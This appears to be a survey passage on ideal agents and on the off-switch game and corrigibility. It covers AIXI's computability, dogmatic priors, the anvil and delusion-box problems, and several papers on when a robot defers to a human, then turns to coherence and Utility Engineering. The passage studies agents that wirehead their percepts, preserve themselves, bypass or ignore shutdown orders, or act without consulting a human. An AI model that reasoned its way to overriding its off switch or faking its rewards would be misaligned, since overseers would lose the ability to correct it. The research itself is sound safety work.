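If a program could compute AIXI's actions, somebody could write a world that runs this program, gives no reward while the agent acts as the program predicts, and gives the maximum reward forever once the agent deviates. That world would be among AIXI's hypotheses. AIXI would learn that it was in this world and would eventually depart from its own policy, which is impossible.

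Some incomputable quantities are easier to approach than others. A computer can try to find out whether a given program will ever print a 1 by running it, answering "no" at first, and switching to "yes" if a 1 appears. The answer changes at most once and ends up correct, but nobody can be sure that a "no" is final. Mathematicians use the term "limit computable" for quantities that a computer can approach in this way. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that AIXI is not even limit computable. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same expected reward, and such ties are too hard to detect. An agent that accepts any action within ε of the best doesn't need to detect them, and Leike and Hutter prove that a version of AIXI with this tolerance is limit computable.

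A small tolerance overturned the ideal result in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but here it lets an ordinary computer approximate the ideal. However, the algorithm gives no error bound at any step, so someone who stops it after a trillion steps can't tell from its output how close the action is to the ideal. The result is therefore weaker than the bounds for agents who nearly share common knowledge.

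An agent that already knows its world is better off, provided the world and the discounting are computable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that a computer can then find an ε-optimal policy, because it can ignore rewards beyond some horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards after step 528 make up less than half a per cent of the largest possible total. But a direct search that far ahead is even less feasible than the twenty-step search in Omohundro's ideal rule.

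Hutter also designed a time-bounded version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl follows the program with the highest estimate among those it can prove never overestimate. A decision takes on the order of t × 2^l steps, so even with a limit of 100 bits it takes about 10³⁰ times as long as running one program. The reliance on proofs is also a weakness, because under one universal prior, the "Gödel prior", AIXItl takes no action at all.

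### Optimal behaviour under a bad prior

The length of a program depends on the programming language, or more formally on the universal machine that runs it. For pure prediction this hardly matters in the long run, because switching to another machine changes the total number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee.

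They start from any computable policy, such as always pressing the red button, and construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow it. About half the weight goes to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent obeys the policy, and pays nothing forever after the first departure. A weight of ε/2 goes to the usual mixture of all programs. The two agree about everything that happens while the agent obeys, so no observation can change their relative weight. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and we scale future totals to the same range, departing from the policy is worth at most

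ε/(1 + ε).

With ε = 0.01, that is 0.0099. An agent that expects 0.5 from the red button will therefore never try the blue one, even if blue would yield 1 every time. More computation would not help it, because its calculations are already perfect.

For any computable policy, including that of the robot that only twitches, AIXI can be given a prior that brings its expected reward within any chosen margin of that policy's in every world. If the agent has a finite lifetime, there is another prior under which every policy is exactly optimal, because random bits are expected to scramble the agent's actions before they have any effect. Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable worlds, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. Calling a machine close to AIXI therefore implies nothing about its behaviour unless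 one specifies the prior.

These priors are contrived. Leike and Hutter concede that the scrambling prior is unnatural, since its shortest program must be longer than the agent's whole life. They show that a universal prior can behave this badly, not that a typical one does. One remedy is to make the agent explore more than it calculates is best. But Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that random exploration can incapacitate an agent, which may then count as optimal only because its actions no longer make any difference.

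### The anvil

In a thought experiment, an anvil hangs by a rope over the computer that controls a robot, and the robot can cut the rope. An agent that understood its situation would leave the rope alone, but critics of AIXI argue that a robot running something like AIXI might cut it to see what happens.

AIXI's hypotheses describe how percepts follow from actions. None of them can represent the fact that the calculation choosing those actions runs inside the computer under the anvil. A world containing AIXI would have to perform AIXI's incomputable calculation, but AIXI's hypotheses include only worlds that a computer can at least approximate from below.

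AIXI can represent something similar to death, because its hypotheses include worlds that stop producing percepts. It counts everything after such an ending as zero reward. The original definition of value over an unlimited future counted rewards only in futures that never end, so an agent certain to die someday would value every action at zero. Leike and Hutter use a definition that also counts rewards received before an ending. Negative rewards would make an ending attractive, as in Krakovna and Kramar's model of shutdown.

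Even with suitable rewards, AIXI must guess which events would end its percepts, and it has never experienced one. Suppose the robot earns 0.5 per step, which with a discount factor of 0.99 is worth 50 in total. Its remaining hypotheses are that the falling anvil changes nothing, that it ends the percepts (worth 0), or that it brings the maximum reward forever (worth 100). If the last two have probabilities p and q, cutting the rope is worth

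50(1 − p − q) + 100q = 50 + 50(q − p).

The robot cuts the rope whenever q is greater than p. Someone who knows what is under the anvil would set p close to 1, but AIXI has to derive both p and q from program lengths and observations of other things.

Hutter has long argued that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head, because people who believed in an immaterial soul mostly took care of their bodies. But people feel pain, and those who can't often injure themselves badly. A designer could imitate pain with sensors that lower the reward when something threatens the computer, but would then be supplying the knowledge that AIXI lacks.

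Cole Wyeth, who works on AIXI with Hutter, has a more precise reply about what AIXI concludes after somebody interferes with its actions, for instance by putting electrodes in its circuits. Under the usual definition, AIXI treats the altered actions as its own past choices, so it learns nothing about the world from the fact that they differ from what it would have chosen. Wyeth's modified agent instead recalculates what it would have chosen at every past step. If it can also see its own arm, it can notice that the arm sometimes fails to do what it chose, and can learn the rules by which this happens.

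Wyeth proves that this works for any computable form of interference. The modified agent earns exactly the reward that ordinary AIXI would earn in a world whose rules already included the interference. Engineers could therefore tamper with the computer in small, harmless ways until the agent had learned that disturbing the computer disturbs the arm. The simplest extrapolation would be that crushing the computer disturbs the arm permanently. This evidence raises p in the calculation above.

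The theorem covers only interference that occurs between a correct choice and its execution. An anvil destroys whatever makes the choice, and Wyeth extends the result from small disturbances to that case only informally. Lesser damage, such as a faulty memory chip, might corrupt the recalculation itself. A physical machine would also have made its earlier choices with rough methods, so if it later got a faster computer, its own past decisions might look like interference. Wyeth suggests that such an agent might seek more computing power to reduce this apparent interference, but he has not been able to prove it. His plan also requires the agent to survive until the engineers have finished teaching it. The reply refutes the claim that an agent of this general kind could never learn to avoid the anvil, but it doesn't show that a close approximation to AIXI would learn to do so unaided.

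### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau examine an agent that survives but can control what it perceives. A "delusion box" sits between the world and the agent's sensors. As part of each action, the agent can send the box a short program that rewrites the next percept before the agent receives it.

An agent that maximises reward will program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. It doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and r the average reward the agent expects in a world with a box if it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if a world without a box would pay the maximum. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

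P > 1/(2 − r).

For r = 0.5 the threshold is two thirds, and for r = 0.9 it is about 91 per cent.

Giving the agent a goal instead of a reward does not solve the problem if the goal refers to percepts. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 once its percepts show that it has reached the goal, and this utility halves with each step of delay. If actually reaching the goal takes 20 steps and faking the percepts takes three, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2⁻¹⁷, or about one in 131,000. Everitt and colleagues' theorem about goal preservation does not rule this out, because the agent keeps its utility function intact and feeds it false evidence. An agent that gets utility for predicting its percepts also uses the box, to make them easy to predict. The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge, because it learns nothing about the world from percepts it has written itself.

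Ring and Orseau also let the world read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only change the world can make is to replace the agent with a program that always sets its own reward to zero. A reward maximiser with a delusion box then receives full reward exactly as long as its code stays intact, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent that aims only to survive. They expect something similar under more realistic conditions, though they present their results as "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems.

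Small errors in choosing don't change these conclusions much. If an agent is sure of the box and would average 0.5 without it, leaving the box alone means giving up half the attainable reward, far more than any small tolerance permits. More computing power makes the problem worse, because a better learner discovers the box sooner. The conclusions do depend on the agent choosing actions for their predicted reward or utility. Turner argued that training on a reward does not ensure this.

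### Definitions that no longer make sense

An embedded agent is part of the environment it models and changes. Demski and Garrabrant argue that several standard definitions do not carry over to such agents. The first is the definition of the best action, which requires a function that gives the outcome of each possible action. A video-game player has such a function, because the game responds to whichever button he presses. An embedded agent's choice is itself a fact about the world, and only one of its possible choices will happen. If the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it won't take action A, then A has probability zero, and the probability of any result given A is 0/0, which is undefined.

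Making the agent occasionally take each action at random would avoid the division by zero. But an action taken at random can have different consequences from the same action taken deliberately, for instance when other people can predict deliberate choices.

Agents that reason by formal proof have a worse problem. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. Now consider the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0":

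1. If the agent found a proof of this statement, it would take the 5.
2. The statement would then be true. Its first half would be correct, and logic counts its second half as true because the agent doesn't take the 10.
3. One can therefore prove that a proof of the statement would make it true.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, any statement with this property has a proof.

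With enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the 5. With a shorter search, it would have found no proof and taken the 10, so the extra computing power causes the mistake. Demski and Garrabrant admit that making the 10 the default is cheating slightly. In a more symmetrical version, the outcome depends on the order in which the agent searches for proofs.

Bayesian learning also loses its usual justification. Its guarantees assume that the truth is among the hypotheses, but an agent smaller than its world can't store even one complete description of that world. Adding memory doesn't help, because the new memory is also part of the world the agent has to describe. It also becomes unclear where the agent ends. If two identical programs have had identical experiences, each might regard itself as choosing for one or for both. So although AIXI may be the limit of ever larger computers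 outside the world, it is not the limit of those inside it, much as the infinite cylinder was the wrong model for a stretched ellipsoid.

### Ideals that allow for limits

Several researchers have tried to define ideals that a physical agent could meet in principle. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, does this for beliefs about logic and mathematics. It treats the probability of a statement as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. It requires that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This is weaker than demanding that nobody can run a money pump, because it ignores traders whose strategies take too long to compute.

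Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this requirement and that its probabilities eventually converge to coherent values. For example, it will learn to give each possible value of a remote digit of π a probability of about one tenth long before it can calculate the digit, if no fast method does better. The algorithm is computable but far too slow to use. Its guarantees concern the long run and put no useful limit on how bad its beliefs may be at a given time. It also doesn't specify how an agent should act on its probabilities.

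Andrew Critch's work on Löb's theorem concerns agents that reason about one another. In one example, two programs play the prisoner's dilemma once and can read each other's code. Each cooperates if it finds a proof, at most k symbols long, that the other will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. In *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019), Critch proved a version of the theorem that tracks proof length, and used it to show that both programs cooperate if k is large enough. Neither can be exploited, because each cooperates only after proving that the other will.

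The original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, so this is a case where a result about ideal reasoners still holds under a finite limit. But the programs must have exact copies of each other's code, and checking every proof of up to k symbols takes time that grows exponentially with k. No comparable proof is available for two large neural networks.

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, from 2021, treats the agent as part of the world. A hypothesis describes the physical universe together with the results of computations, and a mathematical procedure determines which computations that universe is running. The agent is one of these computations, so it needs no special channels for input and output. The agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one and prepares for the worst case in the set, so it can use hypotheses that describe only part of the world.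 Kosoy gives exact definitions and proves some of their basic properties. The theory is still far from anything a computer could run, and in its basic form it can't treat the running of a computation as bad, which rules out ordinary goals such as preventing suffering.

### Universal agents inside their own hypotheses

Other researchers keep AIXI and change what its hypotheses cover. The most direct change is to predict the agent's own actions with the same programs that predict its percepts. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the result "joint AIXI" and prove that it can fail in a trivial world where each percept repeats the action before it. For some sequences of actions that follow no computable pattern, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this rule, because trying to predict the actions interferes with predicting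 the percepts.

Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 lets joint AIXI learn any deterministic world, whatever actions it takes. Whether this extends to worlds that involve chance is unknown. Wyeth and Hutter note that their failure case assumes an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI might never choose those actions itself, so the theorem doesn't show that it would behave badly in practice.

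Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano described in 2015, address the reason that AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it, such as whether a program will print 1 with probability above one half. A program could query the oracle about itself and then do the opposite, which would make either definite answer false. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering yes or no with equal probability, so the program prints 1 with probability exactly one half.

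An agent with access to a reflective oracle can consider hypotheses in which the world contains agents like itself. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a computer can approach the behaviour of these agents by running for longer. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as a better result than anyone has shown for AIXI, but they call the agents' unlimited computing power a serious limitation.

Meulemans and colleagues extend this approach to agents that treat themselves as part of their environment. Each hypothesis describes an entire universe that produces the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so the agent is uncertain about itself too. Its own choices are therefore evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose an agent in the earlier prisoner's dilemma believes that its opponent will make the same choice as it does with probability c, whichever choice that is. Cooperating is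 worth 3c and defecting is worth c + 5(1 − c), so the agent cooperates if c is above 5/7. Unlike exact proofs about source code, this reasoning can still work when the two agents differ somewhat.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that a suitable predictor exists whose hypotheses include universes containing agents that use it. If these agents plan further ahead and choose more accurately over time, each one's behaviour eventually comes close to the best response to its beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. An embedded agent might treat a departure from its habits as evidence that it lives in a bad universe, which makes the problem of dogmatic priors worse.

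The result also fails for some agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, even when the true universe is among their hypotheses. This is a concern for practical agents, which nearly always have a limit on how far ahead they plan. However, the counterexample depends on a specially chosen universal machine.

The agents in these theorems are incomputable and must all consult the same oracle, which in effect supplies mutually consistent predictions in advance. The theory doesn't yet cover how an agent could safely change its own goals or decision procedure. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that neural networks which predict both actions and observations resemble their agents, but they expect any practical approximation to leave the true universe out of its hypotheses. They say it is an open question whether its predictions would then deteriorate gradually or fail badly.

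## Safety guarantees proved for ideal agents

Some results about ideal agents are reassuring, but they have to pass the same test before we apply them to real systems. The best-known concerns an agent that aims to satisfy a human's preferences but is unsure what they are. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved that under certain conditions such an agent has no reason to disable its off switch. Other researchers have since relaxed the conditions one by one.

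### The off-switch game

A robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or presses the off switch. The action is worth U to the human, and not acting is worth 0. Both the robot and the human aim to maximise the human's utility, but only the human knows U. The robot has a probability distribution over U.

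A rational human lets the action go ahead if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0, and

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The right-hand side is the value of the better of the other two options, so waiting is never worse than either. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. In effect, the human's decision gives the robot free information about U.

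Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10, and the robot assigns probability p to −10. Acting is worth 10(1 − p) − 10p = 10(1 − 2p), while waiting for a rational human is worth 10(1 − p). At p = 0.2, acting is worth 6 and waiting is worth 8.

Unlike most agents, this robot has no reason to avoid shutdown, because the human presses the switch only when the action would work against the robot's own goal. If the switch were triggered at random, waiting could never be better than the best of the other two options.

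### How much human error the guarantee allows

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability q. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − q and a bad one with probability q, so waiting is worth

10(1 − p)(1 − q) − 10pq = 10(1 − p − q).

This is more than 10(1 − 2p), the value of acting, only when q is below p. At p = 0.2, the robot will wait for any human who errs less than 20 per cent of the time. At p = 0.01, it will wait only for one who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. (If p is above one half, the robot's alternative is to switch itself off, and waiting is better when q is below 1 − p.)

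For any fixed p above zero, the guarantee holds if the rate of human error is small enough. But no single error rate above zero is small enough for every such p, so the guarantee weakens as the robot grows more confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of the human's utility will wait only if the human is perfectly rational.

Sometimes the robot should not wait for a human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has fairly good information about what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

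The threshold also depends on what is at stake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the calculation to any beliefs the robot may have and to humans whose error rate differs between good and bad actions. If the bad outcome is −100 instead of −10, a robot with p = 0.01 will wait for anyone who errs less than about 9 per cent of the time. People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In the original paper's model of human error, the chance that the human lets the action go ahead is

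1/(1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less rational human. With β = 5, the human makes the wrong decision about 12 per cent of the time when U is ±10, but less than once in 20,000 decisions when U is ±50.

The robot may be imperfect too. Waiting for a perfectly rational human gains it only 10p, or 0.1 when p is 0.01. A robot that accepts any result within 0.1 of the best attainable utility could therefore bypass even a human who never errs.

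If the robot's p is accurate, refusing to wait is in the human's interest on average. The danger is that the robot may be overconfident. Suppose it puts p at 0.01 when the action is equally likely to help or harm, and the human errs 5 per cent of the time. The robot then acts without consulting the human, in the kind of case off switches are meant for. Acting is worth nothing on average, whereas waiting would have been worth 4.5.

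### Wrong models of what people want

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and learns the human's preferences from these orders. The paper proves that the optimal robot always obeys if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If the human is imperfect, the robot eventually obeys only orders to take the best action, and it gets more reward than a robot that always obeys.

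They then gave the robot a wrong model of the human. A mistake about how often the human errs doesn't change the actions of a robot that adopts whichever preferences make the orders so far most likely. It multiplies all of the robot's estimated utilities by the same number, so the best action stays the same. The optimal robot also weighs its prior beliefs against the orders, so the same mistake can change what it does, which makes the approximate method more robust here than the ideal one.

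Mistakes about what the human might care about are more serious. In the model, the human's utility is a weighted sum of an action's features, and the robot has to learn the weights. If the robot's list of features includes irrelevant ones, it is more obedient than it would be with the right list and still ends up doing as well as possible. If the list is missing features that matter, the robot is less obedient than it should be and can do worse than one that always obeys.

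To see why, suppose the robot knows of two features and can choose between three actions, which score −1, 0 and 1 on both. Whatever the weights, one of the two extreme actions is at least as good as the middle one. A human might still order the middle action because of a third feature. None of the robot's hypotheses makes the middle action the best one, so it disobeys.

Milli and colleagues suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, such as the first ten orders. After each order, it works out whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its only evidence about the human. A robot with a good model would nearly always have obeyed, so frequent disagreement suggests that features are missing. In that case, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, robots with missing features did better with this test than without it, and the other robots did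 no worse.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considered errors in the robot's own code. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework on which the off-switch game is based.) In his example, a safe option is worth 1 and a risky option is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and takes the risky option to be worth either 2 or 54.

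The faulty robot is still uncertain about what the human wants, but it prefers the risky option under both of its hypotheses, so nothing the human says can change its choice. Its p in the threshold above is zero. A faulty robot loses 50 in 5 per cent of all games, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no game can yield more than 2, the human would do better not to use the robot. Letting the human order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores the order.

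The theorem fails here because it assumes that the robot's beliefs after hearing the human are correct given the evidence. Carey points out that an off switch is meant for cases where everything else has gone wrong, so a guarantee that requires an error-free prior and reward function cannot replace a working switch. He also describes a robot that would pass the test proposed by Milli and colleagues. The robot cannot tell a good action from a bad one, so it predicts the human's orders perfectly and then performs the bad action every time.

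One remedy is to hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders. The human can then order the safe option and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. This works until the robot finds a way to avoid the situations in which the button operates. A large reward for shutting down would remove the reason to avoid them, but it would make the sound robots shut down as well. Carey also considers a shutdown reward exactly equal to what the robot would expect from carrying on. The robot then accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would reduce its reward at all, and avoids the button if doing so would increase its reward even slightly, so a tiny change in its circumstances reverses its behaviour.

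A robot without any programming error may also fail to learn what people want. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an AI agent might not value learning, and that one that does might still fail to learn our actual preferences. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies a limit on what a robot can learn from even a perfectly rational human. Suppose two goals are equally likely, and the human takes an action that is the single best one for the first goal but ties for best with one other action for the second. If the human breaks ties at random, seeing this action raises the probability of the first goal only to two thirds.

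### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and kept the others, including a perfectly rational human. They found that the best possible robot sometimes bypasses the human.

In their example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has a piece of code that works on only one of the two versions, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

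| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and to agree on version 2.0, where it is 2. The overall average payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the robot instead runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code, the human still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, and the overall average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. If the robot could tell her which code it has, always waiting would be best again, because she would allow only the two combinations that work, for an overall average of 2.

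More generally, the robot can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between these extremes, the robot may defer less as the human learns more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best robot always waits when the human knows only the first digit of her version number. When she knows the whole number, the best robot asks about one kind of code and runs the other without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, so the human gains from knowing more even though the robot defers less.

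Limited communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which letting the robot send one extra message makes it go from always waiting to almost never waiting. Bringing a real situation closer to the ideal can thus move behaviour further from the ideal result, as Lipsey and Lancaster found for markets.

The robot bypasses the human only when this raises her expected payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that this may still do harm, because the payoff in the game may not capture everything she cares about. They say it is an open question how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

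### Imperfect humans who state their preferences

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, changed both how the robot learns and how the human errs. The human first sends the robot a list of her choices, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto. The robot uses a statistical model to estimate her utility function from these, then decides whether to try a new recipe, keep the old one or ask her. If her judgements are noisy, uncertainty about her utility is necessary for the robot to defer to her, but not sufficient. A robot that is certain of her utility never gains by asking, while an uncertain robot may or may not ask, depending on how its uncertainty compares with the noise in her judgements.

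They obtained similar results for a human who cannot tell two options apart when their utilities are close. A robot that knows the utilities has no reason to ask her about such a pair. They also considered a human with several utilities, such as one for taste and one for health, but could prove results only for cases where one option is better overall. When each option is better in some respect, the robot's choice is undetermined.

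In all of these cases, asking did not reduce utility. If it does, a robot that is certain of the human's utility never asks, even if she is perfectly rational. In the example with +10 and −10, if asking reduces utility by c, waiting is better than acting only if 10(p − q) > c. At p = 0.01, the robot bypasses even a human who never errs if c is above 0.1. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results of the off-switch game require that human feedback not reduce utility. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) combines utility losses from asking and overseeing with private information on both sides.

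Benavoli and colleagues also relaxed the assumption that the robot calculates perfectly. They ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did, and which of three approximate methods they used to calculate it made little difference. In this game, then, a robot can calculate roughly and still defer, as long as it represents its uncertainty. However, the simulated robots all started from the correct prior, which Benavoli and colleagues say is unlikely in practice.

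### What the theorem was meant to show

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used their off-switch game to find out where an incentive to accept correction could come from. They compared it to the prisoner's dilemma, as a simple model that stands in for many complicated situations, and did not claim that real AI systems will leave their off switches alone. In the game, the incentive comes from the robot's uncertainty about what people want, combined with people's reasonably good ability to choose what they want. One limit they listed is that a robot with another source of information about what people want might disable the switch, consult that source, and only then decide.

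This result is for people who design agents, in Wentworth's sense. A single example is valuable to them because it disproves the claim that any agent which maximises expected utility must resist shutdown. The result is much less informative about a network that nobody has managed to give the right aim. As *Corrigibility Transformation* points out, the theorem assumes that the AI is already trying to maximise a human's utility, and getting an AI to do that is a difficult open problem.

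The original paper also warns designers that an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. A designer can still accept some loss in exchange for a margin of error. Suppose the designer never lets the robot's p fall below 0.1, so that it waits for anyone who errs less than a tenth of the time. With a human who errs 5 per cent of the time, this rule loses 0.4 per decision when the true chance of harm is 0.01 and gains 4.5 when it is one half. The rule produces a net gain if the robot is overconfident in this way in more than about 8 per cent of cases. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty caused greater losses as the robot had more actions to choose from.

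Other designs do not rely on the robot's uncertainty. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system contains large errors. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) proposes an emergency stop as an extra safeguard in case a learning agent's values diverge catastrophically from people's. *The Oversight Game* (2025) leaves aside what the human wants and examines when people should use their limited capacity for oversight.

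Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a guarantee with a stated error. His agent has five separate objectives: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. Their weights differ enough that success at the task can't make up for a failure to defer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for utilities in which some values outweigh any amount of others, which violates the continuity axiom.

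Nayebi proves that the chance of violating any of the safety objectives stays bounded even if the agent has learned each objective with a mean squared error of ε and its planning is ε short of optimal. The bound covers many small errors at once, over many steps, and extends to copies the agent makes of itself. But it gives little protection against a large error such as Carey's sign error. Nayebi also shows that if an attacker can modify the agent, no general procedure can determine whether the modified agent will ever resist correction, although one can check this for a limited number of steps.

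## Whether more capable systems come closer to the ideal

Nayebi's bound is useful only for an agent whose planning is already close to optimal. Omohundro's argument similarly assumes, as its first premise, that a capable AI system will be close to an ideal maximiser of expected utility. He expected designers and self-improvement to bring systems close to this ideal. Other writers have since given more careful reasons for the premise, and researchers have begun to look for signs that it holds in language models.

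In Yudkowsky's version, a sufficiently powerful agent will look coherent to us. If people could see an inconsistency that hindered the agent, an agent much more capable than people could presumably see it too, and would have removed it. This argument covers only the flaws that people can detect. A novice can't find the mistakes that a perfect player could find in a strong chess program's moves. An agent could therefore look coherent to us and still be too far from the ideal for a particular theorem to apply.

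### A force towards coherence

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defends the weaker claim that coherence arguments can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She grants Shah's point that any behaviour maximises some utility function. But coherence also depends on the preferences and beliefs a system actually has, so an observer can't establish it just by finding a utility function that fits the system's actions.

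Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to pay $7 for a version with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes. Some utility function ranks exactly this series of purchases highest. But if the program really wants the user to have a good membership and to keep their money, and weighs these two goals differently in each comparison, then it is wasting the user's money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

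Grace describes three ways such a reason could take effect: the agent might reform itself, its makers might reform it, or more coherent agents might outcompete it. She expects a reformed agent to resemble the original with less internal conflict. If it was indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones, it will more probably settle on twelve than come to value one particular sequence of trades. Inconsistency also wastes effort, as in a company that keeps changing its chief executive and reversing its policies. A more coherent agent should therefore usually pursue its goals more forcefully, so this process is unlikely to produce the twitching robot.

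She doesn't know how strong the force is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still violate expected utility theory in well-known experiments. Her later summary, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), lists conditions for the force to change an agent without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences. The likely loss must be large enough to deserve attention and must motivate the agent to become coherent. One reader of the original essay added that an agent might prefer an easy fix for the particular trades that cost it money. The agent with the mugs did this when it adopted a rule about past offers.

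A language model in training does not usually choose its own updates, so most of the pressure toward consistency has to come from its developers and the training process. Training removes an inconsistency only if the inconsistency lowers the score.

Shah accepts that a system which already cares about fairly simple things has a reason to become more coherent. He had doubted only that being intelligent would lead a system to care about anything. He thinks a superintelligent system probably would have goals, but he could imagine a superintelligent expert system that had none. He and Grace eventually largely agreed that the pressure to become more coherent probably doesn't act on systems without any goals, and that its strength in other systems is unknown.

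Ngo's reply rested on his more basic objection that coherence is not well defined for real systems. Grace appeals to an agent's internal preferences, but she comes closest to defining them when she describes the behaviour they tend to produce. Ngo compared expected utility to the "health points" of a video game character, who dies when the points run out. Health points clearly have something to do with health, and one could prove theorems about them. Another commenter answered that such a number would greatly help doctors decide which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but thought that a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with the most health points would do badly, because the concept means nothing at the level of cells and tissues. Likewise, a utility function might predict which outcomes a network chooses but explain very little about how the network works.

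Shard theory, a hypothesis about how people and trained networks acquire values, offers a rival account of what training produces. It holds that learning creates many separate influences on behaviour, each active in situations like the ones that formed it, and that these compete to determine what the system does. Grace's force could act on these influences where they conflict and the system does worse as a result, but it has less to act on when they operate in different settings. For example, an assistant might be frugal when it books travel and lavish when it buys software. It could get more for the same money by spending less on software and more on travel, but neither kind of purchase looks like a mistake by itself. If shard theory is right, such differences between contexts could survive a large increase in ability.

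### Fitting a utility function to a language model

The best evidence that language models are becoming more coherent comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They tested 23 models on a list of 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question named two outcomes, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

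Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utility function on choices they had not used to fit it, and it was more accurate for larger models. Preference cycles also became rarer as models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the quarter expected if a model chose by tossing a coin. More capable models also valued a gamble closer to the average utility of its outcomes. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

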